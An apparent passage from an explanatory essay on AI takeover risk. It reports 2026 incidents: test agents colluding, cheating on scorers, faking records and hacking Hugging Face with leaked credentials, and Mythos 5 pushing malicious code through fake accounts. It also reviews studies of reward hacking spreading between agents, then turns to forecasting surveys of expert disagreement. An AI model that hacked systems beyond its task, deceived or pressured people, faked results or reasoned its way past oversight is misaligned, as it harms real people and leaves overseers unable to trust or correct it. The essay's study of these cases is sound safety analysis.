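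METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents began communicating, even though OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. The agents shared a store of software packages, where some that were looking for a way to cheat noticed traces of the others and began leaving messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

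Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agents needed only about four hours to find a way to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the research paper about the test and wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and persuaded them to ruin their own attempts so the group could learn something.

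The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, grew out of this effort. One agent found working login details exposed on the internet, and by 11 July about 700 agents were taking part. They got into private databases and code, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one refused because it considered the attack malicious.

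It is therefore well established that the agents in this case coordinated and acted beyond their instructions, but the evidence of deception is more mixed. At least 20% of the agents METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked results. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, and in their written reasoning the agents discussed fooling the scorer rather than people. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

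That reassuring finding is less certain than the rest. The records were so long that METR left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The reviewing agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. METR couldn't rule out that the reviewing agents had lied.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents gained power in the plain sense that they took control of other people's accounts and computers. Most of the evidence is against the further inference that they had a lasting wish for power. The agent that had sent out so many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, though its record ends soon afterwards. After Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, one agent considered getting a new credential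 but decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that this route no longer worked.

A milder explanation is that the agents were too persistent. Developers train models to keep trying when a task is hard, and a model that has learned this too well may use any available means. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent". One researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

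This explanation is probably right, but it is a weak objection to the takeover argument. Instrumental convergence predicts that systems will seek power because it helps with some other goal, and these agents broke into a company because it might help them pass a test. The case is also stronger evidence than OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, because the July instructions limited agents to the specified flaw.

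The milder explanation matters more for how long such a system would want power. An agent that needs a passing score by the end of the week has a reason to steal a password but little reason to control a country's power grid for thirty years. A takeover would require much longer-term goals. Companies have reason to build systems with such goals, but the agents at Hugging Face are weak evidence about how those systems would behave.

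### An attack on a real developer

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

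In the worst case from a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

The set-up made this more likely. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. Cyber Daily, a security news site, reports that AISI had also configured the tasks incorrectly, which left them with no apparent solution. Nor had AISI told the models not to manipulate people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. (Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.)

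Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning characters in the test. If it had good reason to think they were fictional, the attack would be an unfortunate mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue its task. They also asked it separately about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

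With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking when it continued the task, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

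Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. If these had been ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the opposite conclusion.

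The replays have two weaknesses. They began after the model had prepared its attack, so they measured how readily it would abandon a plan rather than how often it would form one. They were also simulations, and a model that suspected this might have attacked without expecting to hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison for this reason. But the original attack took place on the real internet, where believing that the victims were fictional did not protect them.

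As at Hugging Face, nothing suggests that the model sought power beyond the duration of the task. The findings about oversight are more worrying. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people regain control because they can read their AI's reasoning. AISI's staff could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and it often included the claim that no real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues report that after an earlier incident, Anthropic concluded that its own monitoring would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

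### How cheating spreads between agents

The agents at Hugging Face joined in quickly. More than 90% of the 533 active on the message board at the time took part in the attack. This alone doesn't show whether they influenced one another or would each have done the same independently.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested the effect of other agents directly, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty and rejected correct solutions. An agent could pass this test only by writing code to fool it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid varied what it contained.

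| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from 4% to 94% is too large to dismiss. So a company could test a model alone, find that it almost always follows the rules, and then see it break them in a team.

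Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents sometimes started cheating on their own. In teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Many agents therefore seem to have assumed that cheating was allowed if the code would be accepted, even though their instructions said otherwise.

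However, the agents were copying a trick that worked, not conspiring, and passing a programming test gave them no power over anyone. Honest agents also influenced the others. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated anyway.

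The habit didn't last well either. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those whose first record was empty). When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Agent-4 keeps its hidden aim for months and builds it into its successor.

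### Whether newer models behave better

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never attacked the maintainer in AISI's replays. In Vaid's study, it never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model noticing that it might be in a test, since its reasoning mentioned this more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because of awareness of tests. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could be as dangerous as Mythos 5 in real use.

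The trend isn't the same at every company. *Updates on AISI's work*, a page on AISI's blog, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. This result is also hard to interpret, since a model might attack because it is sure that it is in a simulation and nobody will get hurt. AISI's researchers still advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously. Mythos 5 was also ready to conclude that its victims were simulated when they were real.

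More reassuringly, these incidents came to light and did fairly little damage, but people were slow to notice them. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper as dating the activity to 25–28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers only on 28 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had found a related problem a few days earlier, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. It paused some tests, fixed the flaw and wiped the messages that agents had left. When it restarted the tests, new agents were communicating again within a day.

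Companies have since searched for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after someone had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This suggests such behaviour is rare, but in most of those records the model probably had no chance to reach a real system, and Anthropic's first, smaller search had missed one of the four cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies.

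### From breaking in to holding power

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In the 2026 edition, published several months before these incidents, Bengio and his colleagues judged that existing systems were not capable of causing loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use.

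The events of July fit that judgement fairly well. For several days OpenAI's agents did things that nobody at the company had approved, but people still had simple ways to stop them. Hugging Face revoked their access. Many of the agents had already stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, though METR doesn't know what it was. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running. Mythos 5 needed the approval of one volunteer programmer, who refused.

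An AI system that dominated humanity in 2050 would have to survive much more than this, because governments could cut its power, seize its data centres or use their armies against it. No experiment has tested whether a far more capable system could withstand those actions. The failure of the 2026 agents is weak evidence that it couldn't, because they were much less capable and weren't trying to.

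Carlsmith's calculation shows how much this gap matters. The incidents bear mainly on his third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that won't seek unintended power, to which he gave a probability of 40%. Changing that to 60% would raise the probability that his first five premises are all true from 5.4% to 8.1%, and changing it to 100% would raise the total only to 13.5%. Some of the remaining doubt is about his next two premises, which cover how much damage power-seeking would do and whether people would stop it. Someone who now expects power-seeking to be common might reasonably raise those probabilities too, but would need other evidence to decide by how much.

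Some questions about motives also remain open, because METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Cotra, who took part in the investigation, personally considers the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get. It would be the last if later systems became better at hiding such behaviour before people learned to prevent it. The faked records at Hugging Face make this a reasonable worry, but they were crude tests, and nobody yet knows how quickly such methods will improve.

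The incidents are much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, because the agents took access that nobody had offered them. METR's own investigation is more relevant, because its three investigators checked what they could but had to trust AI agents for much of their account of what other AI agents had done. They had six days and over a thousand very long records, and they say a similar investigation in that time would have been completely infeasible without AI.

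## Why experts disagree

Forecasters who have read the same arguments about AI can give very different probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the highest probability that any superforecaster gave for AI causing extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The AI experts also disagreed widely, with most of their answers between one in a thousand and near-certainty.

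Some of this variation is each person's own uncertainty, and some is disagreement between people. Someone who thinks AGI could arrive at any time from 2030 to 2070 is uncertain, while two people disagree if one is sure it will arrive in 2030 and the other is sure it will arrive in 2070. On the LEAP panel, about half of the variation is between people, so the difficulty of predicting the future doesn't fully explain why some people expect much more danger than others.

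The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study is still the most thorough attempt to find out why experts disagree. In it, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to explain their disagreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed, to test whether careful argument could narrow the gap between them. The sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. For the worried group, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and looked for people likely to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Because participants were selected this way, the gap between the groups doesn't show how experts in general divide.

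The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, and the typical worried participant put in 31. They wrote their reasons on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might settle their disagreement.

At the start of the study, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The study defines existential catastrophe narrowly, excluding a takeover that people survive. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after GPT-4's release. The arguments themselves therefore seem to have moved people even less than the medians suggest.

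Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. At the end of the study, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out one of the worried group's arguments, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. This is a real gap in understanding, but it seems unlikely to account for a 170-fold difference.

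The medians also make the groups look further apart than they were. The least worried member of the worried group finished at 2.4% and the most worried sceptic at 2%. Some sceptics also found their own numbers alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Measuring what would change someone's mind

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030, and the organisers asked for forecasts on the most promising ones.

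A good crux must have more than one plausible outcome. The sceptics said that two AI disasters in a row, the second killing at least 100,000 people or causing $10 billion in damage, would raise their median forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they saw only about a 0.2% chance of this by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much from waiting to see whether it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore weight each possible change in a forecast by the probability of the event that would cause it.

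In the study's example, a crux has a 20% chance of happening. A forecast of 25% would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The forecast therefore has a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7 points, so it would move by an average of 7.5 points, up or down.

The study's actual measure uses logarithms because the organisers thought that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%. A forecast that moves from r to q scores q × log(q/r) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − r)). With natural logarithms, the fall to 6.2% scores 0.123 and the rise to 29.7% scores 0.006, which gives a weighted average of 0.029. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.562 on average, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as knowing the answer. The typical worried participant's own best crux was worth roughly the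 same share, and the typical sceptic's was worth nearly 10%.

The answer to a question may change two people's views without bringing them closer together, so the organisers also measured how much each question would narrow the gap between a worried person and a sceptic. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

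One participant, a sceptic whom the organisers call Blake, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2%. Another, whom they call Yael, put it at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers combined into 22%. The expected gap between their forecasts is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly 5% smaller than before. If the abilities appeared by 2030, the gap would widen to 30.3 points. It is expected to shrink only because they probably won't appear by then, which would reassure Yael a little.

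### Whether the evidence of 2026 meets the best crux

This question's strict criteria require an evaluator to conclude that leading models can make workable plans to copy themselves without human help, obtain what they need to run, and successfully resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evidence must come from real conditions or a close simulation.

The July 2026 incidents meet at most one of these conditions. OpenAI's agents obtained login details and access to other people's computers, which counts as acquiring resources, at least for a while. But they kept running on OpenAI's machines, and Hugging Face was able to revoke their access. METR's account of the attack doesn't describe them setting up copies of themselves elsewhere or defeating an attempt to switch them off.

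The incidents come closer to another event the study asked about, in which a developer tries to disable or destroy one of its own expensive models after it has sought power. Hacking and manipulating people both count as power-seeking under the study's criteria, and both happened in July. OpenAI paused tests and wiped the agents' messages, which probably falls short of disabling the model. In 2023 the median sceptic gave this event a 5% chance by 2030 and the median worried participant 30%, so the July incidents look more like what the worried group expected. But even if the event had clearly happened, the median sceptic would have been at only 0.2%.

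One event on the list has already happened. AI has solved one of several famous mathematical problems, a group that included the Riemann hypothesis, before the organisers' 2030 deadline. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%. Neither group thought it would change the risk much. The median sceptic's risk estimate was 0.12% if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median worried participant's was slightly lower if it succeeded. So people who now treat the proof as decisive evidence of danger are drawing a conclusion that both groups rejected in advance.

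Participants may not have known their own views well. They spent about ten minutes on most of these forecasts. The worried group's median estimate of the risk after the two escalating disasters was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on nearly the same question. Worried participants also said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because politicians had started paying attention.

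### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
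| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't quite add up because each figure is a separate median.)

Part of the disagreement is therefore about which outcome people have in mind. With the same 2100 deadline but a broader outcome, the ratio between the two groups' forecasts falls from about 170 to less than 5. However, the difference grows from 20 to 27 percentage points, so the worried group still expected a far more dangerous century.

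The two groups hardly differed on the danger of human misuse of AI. The sceptics gave it a 4% chance of making life much worse for people by 2100, and the worried group gave it 2%. They differed most on the risk of AI deliberately causing extinction, which the worried group put at 12% and the sceptics at 0.02%.

The rest of the disagreement is largely about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100. The study's most direct question about domination was when AI would displace humans as the primary force. The median answer was 2045 in one group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom, out of eleven, answered "never". The year 2050 falls between the two medians, but the sceptics' median doesn't show how likely they thought domination was by then. A sceptic who answered 2450 might still see a 5% chance of it by 2050, or a 0.01% chance.

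### The speed of progress and adoption

Experts can disagree about timing before they even consider who holds power. Sarma and colleagues identify three key disagreements behind different forecasts of AGI and its effects.

| Question | Why change might be fast | Why it might be slow | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will larger versions of current systems become AGI? | More computing power has improved AI predictably | Current designs may not understand cause and effect, and good training text is running out | Whether models that cost $10 billion to train can handle truly unfamiliar tasks |
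| How fast would AGI change the economy? | Rivals compete to adopt it, and AGI could help to install itself | Laws, liability, and the need for robots and factories | Seeing how far more capable systems cope with these barriers |
| How fast would AI improve beyond human level? | AI could do the research that improves AI | Chips, data and good ideas might become harder to get | Companies' own records of how much research AI does |

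Experts disagree about how soon AI will reach human level. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Yann LeCun expects slower progress. He argues that language models can't reach human level because they lack a model of how the world works, have no sensory experience of it, and can't plan. He wants to replace them with systems that learn by observing the world instead of predicting the next piece of text.

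LeCun is less sceptical about timing than his reputation suggests. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. AI could reach human level well before 2050 on that forecast, so he can't be dismissing the danger only because he expects slow progress. He must also expect that people will keep such systems under control or that the systems won't seek power.

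Sarma and colleagues doubt that current evidence can settle much about how fast AI will be adopted. They cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A sceptic can take this as proof that AI's usefulness is exaggerated. Someone who expects fast adoption can answer that the result doesn't apply to AGI, which would need much less supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as a normal technology relies heavily on slow adoption, since they expect institutions to change slowly even if AI improves quickly.

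The evidence from 2026 is most relevant to the third question. Sarma and colleagues warn that automating more AI research wouldn't prove that progress was speeding up, because companies might need the automation just to maintain their pace. METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate partly answers the warning because it measures results as well as effort, but it covers only one company over about a year.

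All three cruxes are about AGI and its effects, and someone could expect fast change on all of them without expecting AI to rule. The 2023 sceptics mostly accepted that very capable AI would arrive this century. Their low estimates depended on what they thought such AI would do and how people would respond.

### Dangerous goals and human responses

The worried participants thought that a very capable system would probably end up with goals that conflicted with human survival, and that nobody knew how to prevent this. The sceptics agreed that this could happen, but thought that most of the huge range of goals a system might have wouldn't require killing everybody. Blake compared humanity to cockroaches, which people kill in their kitchens but don't hunt down in every forest. Others argued that deceiving or attacking people is risky for an AI and takes resources, so training might not favour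 it, or that an AI trained on human writing would pick up human values.

This argument, like the comparison with raccoons in the 2022 tournament, counts against extinction but not against domination. One worried participant, whom the organisers call Teshi, expected AI to shape the planet as people do now, and humans to be in the position other mammals are in today.

The two groups in the study disagreed about whether anybody needed to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 experts chosen by the worried side would accept a theoretical solution. If that happened, the median worried participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 2%, and the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

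They also disagreed about how governments and companies would behave. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of a collective decision, high costs or some other reason. The worried group put the chance at 4%, because it expected competition to push companies and countries ahead whether or not AI was safe. The worried group may have been too pessimistic about this, and some of its members came to think so within weeks, when politicians began to respond.

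### Base rates and long arguments

Some of the disagreement is about which base rate to use, rather than about AI itself. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and good forecasters usually start from one. The sceptics mostly started from the view that the world changes slowly and that frightening predictions about technology, such as the warnings that computers would fail in the year 2000, tend not to come true. The worried group preferred to compare the arrival of advanced AI with the arrival of humans on new continents, where many of the large mammals then died out.

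Forecasters can reach opposite answers from base rates, depending on which comparison they use. No new technology has ever ended humanity, which suggests that the risk from AI is tiny. But the arrival of a more intelligent species has often gone badly for other species, which suggests that the risk is large. The historical record doesn't show which comparison fits AI better. To choose between them, forecasters need an argument about what AI is, even though using a base rate was supposed to make such an argument unnecessary.

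The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post suggested that this might not reflect a general difference in temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably has a flaw. That reader compared the debate to philosophy, in which arguments with plausible premises often convince hardly anyone except the people who make them.

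This is a good objection to extreme confidence, including estimates above 90%, but a weaker defence of an estimate of 0.1%. A forecaster who sees only a 10% chance that the worried group's argument is sound, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, should put the overall risk at 2% at least. Good forecasting records don't settle the disagreement either, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament has so far had almost no relation to how much risk people saw.

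### Peers, incentives and selection

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more, and the worried group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median sceptic said that the researchers' change of mind would make no difference to them.

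Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible. If someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen new evidence. But it also means evidence has to reach each group through people it already trusts, so the two groups converge slowly.

Incentives are harder to assess. The reader who compared the debate to philosophy argued that people in AI safety have more reason to be biased than superforecasters do, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, saying that the AI industry itself has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Companies may well gain from making their products sound powerful, but a company that hopes to avoid regulation also has an obvious reason to play down the danger. And the industry's incentives can't explain why so many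 academics who gain nothing from its products take the risk seriously.

People can also have personal reasons not to want to believe in the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he had resisted thinking about it partly because he might have to act on the answer. He asks whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it.

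Gowers is unusual in describing how his mind changed while he was still undecided. In January 2025 he argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky for three hours, mainly claiming that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill people. He now thinks his old objections are the kind that first occur to anybody, and says that people who rely on them at least need to know the standard replies, such as that a chess program needs no feelings to pursue a win. He became more concerned after reading more, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he is too uncertain to try to persuade readers of any particular view.

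His case suggests that some scepticism comes from not having looked closely. The 2023 study suggests that looking closely is often not enough to persuade sceptics, since those in the study spent 80 hours on the question and didn't change their minds. Both can be true, because people who volunteer to defend a position for two months are probably harder to persuade than a mathematician who admits he hadn't thought much about it.

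### What the public estimates refer to

Newspapers often print individual experts' estimates side by side, although they cover different events and periods.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everybody dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, one of the highest recent figures from someone who has worked inside government. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He gives no date for the deaths, but thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI would need four skills: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He considers these very close to what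 companies already train AI to do.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that he saw a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Yoshua Bengio also takes the threat seriously, although according to the 2026 safety report he led, existing systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control.

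At the low end, LeCun has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, which is 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's original estimate.

| Person | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | Everyone dies because of AI | None | About 50% |
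| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 2036 | More than 10% |
| Hinton | Human extinction | About 2054 | 10–20% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe, including permanent loss of power | 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| Thorstad | The same as Carlsmith | 2070 | 0.00002% |
| LeCun | Human extinction | None | Lower than for an asteroid |

None of these forecasts covers domination by 2050. Hinton's has a date close to 2050, but it covers human extinction rather than AI rule, and either could happen without the other. Carlsmith's covers an event closer to domination, but its deadline is 2070.

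Irving says that his 50% isn't meant to be precise and that it reflects basic debates nobody has settled. But an unsettled debate doesn't by itself imply 50%. If one side says 90% and the other 1%, someone who trusts them equally gets 45.5%, while someone who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right gets 9.9%. Much of the disagreement among thoughtful people in neither camp may come from how much they trust each side.

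Irving also expects these debates to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. The 2023 study gives him some support, since the best question its participants could find would close only about a twentieth of the gap by 2030. But the sceptics said they would be moved by real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour rather than more theory, and evaluators can look for such demonstrations now.
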